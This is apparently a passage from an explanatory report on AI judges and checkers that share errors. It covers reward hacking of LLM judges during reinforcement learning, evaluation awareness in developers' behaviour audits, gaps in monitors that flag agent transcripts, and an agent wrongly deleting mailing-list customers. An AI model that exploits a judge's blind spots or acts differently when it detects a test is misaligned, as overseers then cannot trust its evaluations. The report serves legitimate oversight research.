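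The researchers first tested the checkers on mathematics problems without showing them the correct answers. GPT-4o mini accepted 12 percent of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but 55 percent of those from a model 28 times its size, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5 percent of a mid-sized model's wrong answers. But it also rejected many right ones, so it sent 46 percent of all answers to the stronger model when only 39 percent were wrong, which used up much of the saving.

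Training on the corrections made the cheap models worse. In one run, the true error rate of the answers users would receive ranged from 14 to 32 percent, while the rate according to the checker stayed near 3 percent. Since no real model improved, Rajput and colleagues simulated what would happen if the training worked.

The simulation's task was to sort items into ten classes, and its checker accepted every answer in a blind region that covered 70 percent of the possible items. Wrong answers there never reached the stronger model, so the cheap model received no corrections for them.

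| Simulated system | Error rate of delivered answers after 8 rounds |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.33 |
| Training on corrections | 0.25 |
| Training on corrections and accepted answers | 0.30 |
| Corrections, with random audits of 40% of items | 0.22 |
| Corrections, with four checkers | 0.14 |
| Corrections, with a perfect checker | 0 |

Training on accepted answers raised the lasting error rate from 0.25 to 0.30, because the cheap model learned to repeat the wrong ones. The four checkers had unrelated blind spots, and any one of them could reject an answer. They reduced the share of the cheap model's initial errors that got through from 76 to 40 percent, but every question needed four checks.

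The audits revealed the true answer on a random 40 percent of items, and the hidden errors they found were added to the training examples. At the start, only about a third of items were hidden errors, so most audits did not find one. The comparison may also understate the benefit of audits. If a firm corrected each audited answer before sending it out, a rate of 0.22 would fall to about 0.13, slightly below the rate with four checkers.

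Rajput and colleagues concede that a lasting error rate follows almost automatically from a design that keeps hidden errors out of training. They also warn that the exact figures depend on the simulation and that real blind spots may move as the cheap model changes. The four-checker result depends on the checkers having unrelated blind spots, which may not be true of real models.

### Rewarding whatever the judge accepts

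In reinforcement learning, the model can discover a judge's mistakes and learn to repeat them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that the mistake a model exploits first isn't necessarily the one the judge makes most readily. It depends on this product:

exposure = how often the model produces a flawed answer × how often the judge accepts it

A judge may accept one kind of bad answer 90 percent of the time and another kind 50 percent of the time. If the model produces the first kind once in 1,000 attempts and the second kind 10 times, the first receives an average of 0.9 rewards per 1,000 attempts and the second receives 5. Training is likely to reinforce the second kind first because it is rewarded more often.

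This prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which a model exploited its judge. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were right in only six. The researchers had taught a small model to produce the flawed answers, because it almost never did so naturally, and runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The experiments therefore explain which mistake spreads, but they don't show how often such mistakes spread in ordinary training.

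Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the group of answers to the same problem, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A flawed answer therefore gets a training signal of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight to earn a reward, but only 0.54 if six of the eight do. This means a judge's mistake influences training most on problems where the model rarely finds a right answer.

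Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how an AI judge's errors grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using the judge to mark its answers against rubrics. Every 25 steps, they looked at the requirements the judge had newly marked as met, and counted a mark as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

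| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new marks, medicine | Wrong share of new marks, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about 10 percent of all the medical requirements. The model trained on its verdicts also peaked and then declined on a separate medical benchmark, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. These figures probably understate the problem because they leave out mistakes that any of the three reference models also made.

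The two training judges differed far more in how many mistakes they made than in what kind. Both often gave credit to answers that met only part of a requirement or never stated the required point. A better judge also couldn't make up for the rubric's flaws. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but the original model when they didn't.

Testing the result with a different AI judge may not reveal that training has gone wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges based on Qwen3 to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. When these judges learned only from its scores, models trained against them learned to exploit them, and GPT-OSS-120B gave those models low scores. When the judges also learned from its reasoning, a model could get high scores from both its judge and GPT-OSS-120B without becoming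 better. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also gave such a model high scores. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same developer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a less closely related judge would have scored the model lower.

### When training on AI verdicts works

Training can still work when many verdicts are wrong, if the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20 percent of groups reversed, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the score with correct verdicts, and with 30 percent it was about 2 points lower. These estimates are uncertain, so the true losses could be somewhat larger. If 80 groups push the model in the right direction and 20 push it the opposite way, the net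 effect is still that of 60 groups pushing it the right way. Plesner and colleagues point out that random reversals don't represent persistent blind spots, which push the model the same way every time.

They also replaced the tests with AI judges that read the program and predicted whether it would pass. The model scored 0.49 before training, 0.90 after training with real tests, 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. There was only one training run per judge, but training with even the weaker judge was much better than no training. The judges could read the actual tests, which made their task easier than deciding what a user meant.

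*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. For random errors, the review cites a rule from *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that a model learns in the right direction if its checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In another study in the review, judges with at most 81 percent accuracy made a model worse, and those with at least 92 percent improved it. But accuracy is only a rough guide, because a generally accurate judge can still make a mistake that the model learns to exploit.

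An AI supervisor can help a model that has the potential to outperform it. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. For each task, they trained a small supervisor, then trained a larger student on the supervisor's answers. The student's accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, passing the supervisor's 79.2 percent. Training on true answers would have brought the student to 86.3 percent.

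The student gained most when its mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between the student's gain and the two models' similarity, measured by CAPA, was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for their difference in accuracy. Part of the gain came from the student's existing knowledge, since it often answered correctly where the supervisor was wrong. But it also learned from the supervisor. Of the questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on true answers got wrong, it answered 42 percent correctly.

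Goel and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that the difference between the models causes the gain, which would require making a model less similar without making it worse. The result is still a good argument for using a supervisor that knows different things from the student. It doesn't conflict with the evidence on rewards, because the supervisor labelled a fixed set of questions and the student couldn't search for answers that the supervisor would overrate.

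Some outside checking can protect training that does allow such a search, but the amount needed varies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, true labels for 20 percent of problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, using a reliable checker at every tenth step turned a lasting halt in progress into a delay. Preventing a collapse required a reliable check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the flaw that the faulty checker rewarded.

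## Finding shared errors with and without known answers

Outside checks cost money, so a firm needs to know where its AI judges are likely to be wrong together. Afrin and Shihab prove that the firm can't work this out from the judges' own scores, which are cheap and plentiful, without an outside source of truth or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

### Why more scores don't help

In their model, a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality, plus the judge's general leniency on that request, plus an error specific to the answer. Now raise an answer's quality by some amount h and lower every judge's error by the same amount:

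score = (quality + h) + leniency + (error − h)

The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does every disagreement between judges. The amount h can differ from answer to answer, as long as it averages zero. In this example, three judges score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Quality in case 1 | Errors in case 1 | Quality in case 2 | Errors in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
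| A | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | −1, 0, +1 | 6 | +1, +2, +3 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | −1, 0, +1 | 8 | −3, −2, −1 |

In case 1 the judges are right to prefer A. In case 2 A is the worse answer, but all three judges still prefer it. The six scores fit both cases equally well, and scores from a hundred more judges wouldn't help tell the cases apart if those judges shared the same error.

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) applies similar reasoning to calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in each of 1,000 answers, and either 900 or 700 of them are right. A method that uses no labels receives the same answers and confidence in both cases, so it must give the same estimate of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The true gap is 0 points in one case and 20 in the other, so the estimate is off by at least 10 points in one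 of them.

Wang's conclusion that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration is too strong, because the proof concerns the worst case, and in Wang's own tests models' confidence tended to rise with their accuracy. Unlabelled signals can therefore be useful, but a firm can't tell how useful they are on its own work until it has some labels.

### What contradictions reveal

We can usually assume that a claim and its opposite can't both be true. A model that accepts both has therefore made a mistake, even if we don't know which claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues extend this to two models. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and also accept that it is greater, they must both have accepted the same false claim. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement.

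Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible without labels. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and, without labels, look the same as those of two correct models. The contradictions therefore give a floor of 6 percent for the rate of false agreement, while the true rate is 10 percent.

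Without labels, the rate of false agreement has no useful upper limit. If the two models accept the same claim in 95 of the pairs, the rate could be anywhere from 6 to 95 percent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions, because swapping which claim is true in a consistent pair doesn't change the observed data.

The share of false agreements that the floor catches depends heavily on the models. Their yes-or-no answers often contradicted each other, and the floor caught 71 to 98 percent of false agreements. But much of that came from the models answering yes too readily. The next table corrects for this by adjusting the answers so that they count the same share of claims as true as the mass-mean probes do. These probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers.

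| Dataset | Answers: caught by the floor | Answers: both consistently wrong | Probes: caught by the floor | Probes: both consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual statements | 78% | 1% | 77% | 1% |
| Film review sentiment | 45% | 17% | 34% | 26% |
| Questions about a passage | 33% | 29% | 5% | 73% |
| Whether one text implies another | 30% | 27% | 21% | 47% |

In the remaining cases, one model contradicted itself and the other was consistently wrong. On the three harder datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the floor alone was enough to show that 2 to 11 percent were false.

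The floor is least informative for the models a firm would most like to use, because they rarely contradict themselves. In the mailing-list example, both systems would have accepted "this customer is inactive" and rejected "this customer is active" for all 1,850 customers whom the agent wrongly deleted, so the floor would have been zero. The two claims in a pair must also be real opposites. If an AI system writes the opposites and gets some wrong, so that both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

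### Ranking the approvals

The floor gives a minimum rate but doesn't identify the consistent errors. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector that uses both models' internal numbers to rank the claims they both accepted by how likely each is to be false. When trained on the same dataset, the detector ranked a false claim above a true one from that group 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

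The detector did much worse on datasets it had not trained on, where the figure fell to between 64 and 66 percent, depending on the probe. With mass-mean probes, its ranking was worse than chance for 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and dataset. On the short factual statements, the top tenth of the ranking held 78 percent of the false agreements when the detector had trained on similar statements, and 38 percent when it hadn't.

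A simpler score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranks claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them, with the closest ranked most suspicious. Of the top tenth of claims by this score, 23 percent were false agreements, compared with 10 percent of claims picked at random. That is a worthwhile gain for almost no extra work, although most of the flagged claims were still true.

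A detector that read only the better model did at least as well as one that read both models, and a probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than either, at 90 percent. The best way to find errors that two weak checkers shared was to use a stronger checker. This leaves open how to find the errors that the strongest available checker makes.

### What one label can and can't settle

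To find those errors, a firm needs an anchor, which is a label or measurement from outside the set of models. In the example with answers A and B, an expert who reliably rated B above A would rule out case 1.

But anchors contain errors too. Suppose an answer deserves an 8 and three judges all give it 8, but the expert slips and gives it 6. Measured against the expert, all three judges are 2 points too generous, and the slip looks just like an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that, if the anchor's errors are unrelated to the judges', their whole variance is added to the apparent shared error:

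apparent variance of the judges' average error = true variance + variance of the anchor's errors

Using two anchors can correct for errors in the anchors themselves. For each answer, the analyst measures the judges' average error against each anchor separately and multiplies the two results, then averages the products across all answers. If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, they average out, leaving the true variance of the judges' average error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate was off by no more than 0.002.

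It was far less precise on real data. Afrin and Shihab used school mathematics problems, with the known answer as one anchor and an AI judge from outside the panel as the other. They wanted an upper limit on the variance that would hold with high probability. Their typical variance estimate from 80 pairs of answers was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was useless. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

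Choosing the second anchor is also difficult. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside AI judges from different families and found that the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. At least one judge must therefore have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended requests.

### When the human labels had AI help

Anchors can also share the judges' errors, especially if an AI system helped to make the anchors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) needed quality scores for 54 directories of code. Senior engineers scored 15, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores, on average, scored the other 39. Wahi did this because the alternative was no benchmark at all, and warns that most of the results measure agreement with a model, not with people. If a judge shares an error with the scoring model,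 only the 15 human scores can reveal it.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, asks whether an analyst could measure this contamination instead of assuming there is none. The proposed method needs at least two judges and two anchors. It models each judge's score as the sum of the true quality, an error that all judges share, and an error specific to that judge. It models each anchor's score as the sum of the true quality, some fraction of the judges' shared error, and an error specific to that anchor.

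The method uses covariances, which measure how much two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the shared error has a variance of 0.8, and each anchor includes half of the shared error.

| Scores compared | What they have in common | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | Quality and all of the shared error | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| A judge and an anchor | Quality and half of the shared error | 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 |
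| Two anchors | Quality and a half of a half | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 |

An analyst sees only the last column. Writing JJ for the covariance between judges, AA for that between anchors, and JA₁ and JA₂ for those between the judges and each anchor, Sunkavalli's formula recovers the rest:

variance of quality = (JJ × AA − JA₁ × JA₂) ÷ (JJ + AA − JA₁ − JA₂)

Here that is (2.16 − 1.96) ÷ (3.0 − 2.8), or 1, which leaves the correct 0.8 for the shared error.

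An analyst who assumed the first anchor was clean would attribute all of its covariance of 1.4 with the judges to quality, leaving only 0.4 for the shared error, half the true figure. The second anchor would also seem completely clean, because it has the same covariance with the judges. Sunkavalli found this effect in simulations, where the estimated contamination of the other anchor fell from its true value of 0.5 to about zero as the trusted anchor became more contaminated.

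If the anchors contain all of the shared error, every covariance is 1.8 and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. Human labellers who just accept an AI system's suggestions produce anchors of this kind, and no calculation can recover the missing information from them.

The formula also assumes that a single shared error affects all the judges equally and that everything else is unrelated, which no data can confirm. If people and models overrate confident writing to the same degree, the method counts that preference as quality. Afrin and Shihab's proof has the same problem, except that here the anchors are on the judges' side.

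Sunkavalli's tests can show that the assumption is false but can't prove it true. The main one checks whether every pair of judges has the same covariance. Both real panels failed it. One was three people who had rated 431 stories, and the other was six language models from different providers that had graded 499 answers. When Sunkavalli applied the formula to the models anyway, using artificial anchors with known contamination of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, it gave 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible for a correlation. Nobody has yet applied the method validly to a real panel. It also can't work when judges and anchors both use a short scale such as 1 to 5, as many do. For now, keeping a record of which labels people made without AI help is a better safeguard than correcting for contamination afterwards.

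### How many labels a judge can save

Labels made without AI help are expensive. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models on executive decisions, points out that a second group of experts would give different numbers, and that testing each new model requires the same experts again. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues raise the same concern about clinical text in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*. A firm would like to buy a few expert labels and have an LLM judge label the rest.

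The standard method compares a judge's marks with expert labels on a small sample, then adjusts the judge's overall result by the difference. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge accepts 160 and experts accept 150. The judge is therefore 5 percentage points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 75 percent. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems skip such a correction or use a rough substitute.

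Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels the best version of this method can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then each label is worth at most this many ordinary ones:

value of a label = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. The proof covers random samples and any method that is right on average.

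The next table shows three judges that each mark 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Each judge gives the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000, so each is 90 percent accurate.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Value of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Makes both kinds of error | 850 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 1.25 |
| Catches every wrong answer | 800 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 1.8 |

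Even the judge that catches every wrong answer reduces the number of labels needed by slightly less than half. Choi and colleagues found that most judges increased the number needed, but their method used the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Dorner and colleagues' method also uses the labels to evaluate the model directly, so at worst the judge saves no labels.

In tests on a multiple-choice benchmark and on chatbot replies, the value of a label stayed below 2 in nearly every case and was often much lower. The main exception was a leading model judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge and any model.

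The theorem has exceptions that matter in practice. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could in principle cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. The limit also doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with factoring RSA-896.

An accurate judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 85 right and 5 more. If the judge grades both models against its own answers, A matches it on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, and B matches it on only 90. The judge ranks A above B because A shares more of its errors. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on two-option questions, the whole ranking reverses whenever every model correctly answers all the questions the judge answers correctly.

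### How large a sample finds one shared error

A firm may only want to know whether shared errors are getting through at all. It can take a random sample of the work that both producer and checker passed and have someone check it against ground truth. If a share p of that work is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, that must be no more than 0.05:

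n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The firm needs 149 items if 2 percent of approvals are wrong, and about 1,500 if 0.2 percent are wrong. Measuring the rate takes many more, as the last column shows.

| Approvals that are wrong | Items for a 95% chance of finding one | Items to measure the rate to within a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 550 |
| 2% | 149 | about 3,000 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | about 31,000 |
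| 0.02% | 14,978 | about 310,000 |

"Within a quarter" means, for example, between 1.5 and 2.5 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. The required sample size depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the total amount of work, provided the sample is a small part of it. Finding no errors in a sample of 149 approvals doesn't prove that there are none, but it would be unlikely if 2 percent or more of the approvals were wrong.

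It takes very few checks to find a common error. Of the 2,100 addresses that the agent deleted from the mailing list, 1,850 should have stayed. By checking two deleted addresses at random, the owner would have had a 98.6 percent chance of finding at least one wrong deletion. The agent also left 50 addresses on the list that belonged to people who had closed their accounts. These were harder to find because they were among 3,900 remaining addresses, and the owner would have had to check about 230 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

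Better systems therefore need larger samples. Wang proves a version of this for calibration. A gap between confidence and accuracy as large as the error rate itself becomes detectable only when the number of labels multiplied by the error rate is around 1. Measuring the gap is harder. When labels come from a random sample, the typical error of the best possible estimate is roughly:

(L × error rate ÷ number of labels)^(1/3)

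L describes how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes. With L at 1 and 14,042 labels, the size of the MMLU benchmark, the estimate is accurate to within about 2.2 percentage points for a model that is wrong 15 percent of the time. For a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the margin is 0.9 points, nearly as large as the error rate. Reducing the model's error rate fifteenfold therefore reduces the margin by a factor of only about 2.5.

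Accuracy is easier to measure than calibration, although Wang's title suggests a tax on all verification. With the same 14,042 labels and a 15 percent error rate, the accuracy estimate is good to within about 0.6 percentage points. The formula also leaves out constant factors and assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence. The ordinary sample sizes in the table are a better guide for counting shared errors.

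Long documents raise a different problem, because one error can spoil the whole. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated what it means when a document passes a check of some randomly chosen claims. If a document has n claims, f of them false, and someone checks b, the chance of missing every false one is:

(ways to choose b claims from the n − f true ones) ÷ (ways to choose b claims from all n)

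If a document contains 10 claims, 2 of them false, a checker that examines 5 at random will miss both false claims 22 percent of the time. If the document contains 80 claims, 2 of them false, the same check will miss both 88 percent of the time. Suppose half of all documents are clean and the other half contain two false claims each. A 10-claim document that passes the check then has an 82 percent chance of being clean, but an 80-claim document has only a 53 percent chance, up from 50 percent before the check. To be at least 80 percent sure that a document that passes is clean, the checker must examine 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

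This also assumes that the person or program checking each claim makes no mistakes. An AI checker that shares the producer's errors can check all 80 claims and still miss both.

### Random and targeted samples

A firm can find more errors with the same effort by checking the items most likely to be wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 approvals are wrong, and 45 of those errors are among the 1,000 items that a suspicion score ranks highest. That is roughly the improvement over chance that Gorbett and colleagues got from their simple score. The firm can check 300 items.

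| How the firm chooses 300 items | Errors it finds on average | Typical error in its estimate of the 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all approvals | 6 | 0.8 points |
| At random from the suspicious 1,000 | about 14 | No valid estimate |
| 150 from the suspicious 1,000, 150 from the rest | about 9 | 1.0 point |

The firm can't estimate the overall error rate from the suspicious items alone, because 155 of the 200 errors are elsewhere. It can estimate the rate from the mixed sample if it weights each group by its share of the approvals, which is 10 percent for the suspicious group and 90 percent for the rest. With the mixed sample, the firm finds 50 percent more errors than with the purely random one, but the estimate is slightly less precise.

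The random part also tests the suspicion score. A detector can do worse than chance on new material, and a firm that only checked flagged items would never find out. This matters especially for shared errors, which are often the errors with the highest model confidence. In the simulated cascade with a large blind region, random audits helped because they reached items that the checker would never have flagged.

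Wang shows that an auditor can measure calibration much more precisely by choosing which confidence levels to test than by taking answers as they come. With 2,000 labels, choosing the levels kept the measurement error between 0.8 and 0.9 points for three models.

A firm can also use the labels from any of these samples to choose its next checker. In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) select each extra checker by how much it adds to the verdicts already collected, measured on labelled examples, regardless of which company made it.

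### Evidence from outside the models

Like labels, the result of running a program or an experiment can serve as an anchor. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary judge, which bases its verdict on a piece of work and the information supplied with it, from an evaluator that runs its own checks. If the supplied information lacks the decisive fact, two ordinary judges would both have to guess.

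Suppose answers A and B in the first example are two programs. In case 1, A is better, and in case 2, all three judges are wrong about A in the same way. If A crashes on a fifth of its inputs and B never crashes, case 1 is no longer plausible, whatever errors the judges share.

Running the program helps most with faults that are hard to find by reading the code. Wahi found that AI judges gave too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. In Wahi's system for improving prompts, one model reviews each proposed change, but the system then applies the change, reruns the test cases, and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen. This can catch errors that a second reviewer might miss by sharing the first one's preference for tidy work, though the test cases can still contain wrong expected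 answers.

An experiment can answer questions that reviewing the work can't. For example, if two models agree that a new checkout page will confuse fewer customers, a shop can test this by showing the page to a random half of its visitors and counting how many in each half complete a purchase. Random assignment matters because otherwise the two groups may differ in other ways that affect purchases.

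Later outcomes are often the cheapest way to check models' judgments, since they become known without anyone paying for labels. They are noisy, because luck can make a sound investment fail or a poor one succeed. But this luck usually has nothing to do with how the models were trained, so it averages out over many cases, unlike an error that two models share.

Some errors are also easier to detect from outcomes than others. A firm learns what happened to the work it accepted but seldom what would have happened to the work it rejected. In the shop, the 50 people who closed their accounts might complain when another newsletter arrives. The 1,850 customers dropped by mistake may never notice that they didn't get one, so an owner who relied on complaints would find the smaller error first.

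## When a developer's own models certify its systems

AI developers use their own models as auditors, and some of what the public knows about their systems comes from those audits. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from Claude models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company wants the public, outside organisations and governments to see how far AI is building its own successors.

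### How Claude rated Claude's share of the work

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured automation in its own work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much of the work AI did. Separate Claude models then rated the level of automation on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Work counts as AI-led if AI does most of it from a general request and people only supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

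The Claude that investigates a task and the Claude that rates it could make the same mistake. If a researcher abandons a bad approach after a conversation over lunch, Slack may have no record of the decision, and both Claudes would then give the AI too much credit. People who had done the work could correct this, but IT之家's description of the method includes no comparison with human ratings.

The formula for correcting a judge's total shows how much such a comparison could matter. Suppose the raters recognise 90 percent of AI-led work and mislabel 5 percent of other work as AI-led. If they report that 26 percent of all work is AI-led, the true share is about 25 percent. If they mislabel 15 percent of other work and still report 26 percent, the true share is about 15 percent.

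The February figure is some reassurance because, if the same raters produced it, they can't have mislabelled much more than 1 percent of the work they saw then. But by August, more work was probably close to the line between collaborating and leading, where raters more easily make mistakes. The rise is therefore more believable than the exact August figure. If staff rated 300 randomly chosen tasks themselves, Anthropic would know the share to within about 5 percentage points.

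### Why developers do it anyway

People could not do all of this checking. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to IT之家, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them before the agent could act. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read the roughly 50 with the highest priority. Reading all of the flagged transcripts, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

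Reading those 50 transcripts may well be the best use of the reviewers' time, but if a monitor and an agent both misclassify a harmful action as harmless, the transcript won't be among the 100,000 flagged. To find such cases, people would also have to read some unflagged transcripts.

Speed is another reason a developer might use its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and risks, is dated 1 September. The company released two more models by 11 November, about ten weeks later. METR's outside assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, though it covered only one question.

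Insiders also have better access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A developer can run its own model on confidential material without showing that material to anyone else.

The same reasons apply to OpenAI, whose code generator and code reviewer share one underlying model.

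### Who judged the newest models

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping users do harm. The system card for a later model, Mythos 5.2, also includes an automated behavioural audit. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists human trials in biology, a report by METR and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute among the card's other contents.

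*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one part of the automated audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The passage cheema quotes from the card does not name the judge model.

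This creates a shared error that no choice of judge can fix. Suppose a model notices that it is being tested and therefore refuses to delete a log that it would delete in deployment. Every judge who reads the transcript, whether a human or an AI from any developer, will correctly report that the model refused, but they will all be wrong about what it does in deployment because they share the same unrepresentative evidence. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little idea of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to trust the rest of the audit.

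The biology trials relied more on people. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on two kinds of problem, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They also found that the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers only loosely related to the problem. A grader from the same model family might well have misjudged the same things and given the reports higher marks.

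People at Anthropic make the final decision about risk. Mowshowitz agrees with most of those decisions but thinks they rest on gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. He wants the company to specify in advance which results would cross a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The report lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

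### What an outsider found

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

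*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version, the company gave a central estimate just under two but considered a factor above two plausible overall. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling due to AI and described outside testing as consistent with that.

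The numbers hardly conflict. If AI caused 80 percent of an increase in pace from 1 to 2, AI alone raised it to 1.8, still below 2. But METR's uncertainty easily includes values above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could report this because it had seen the private report, so its contribution came more from independence and access than from any difference in models.

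The audit still depended on Anthropic, which could remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check it.

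METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. This would matter little for a calculation that METR's staff could rerun in ordinary software. It could matter more if a model helped interpret ambiguous evidence, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Grading an audit on three scales

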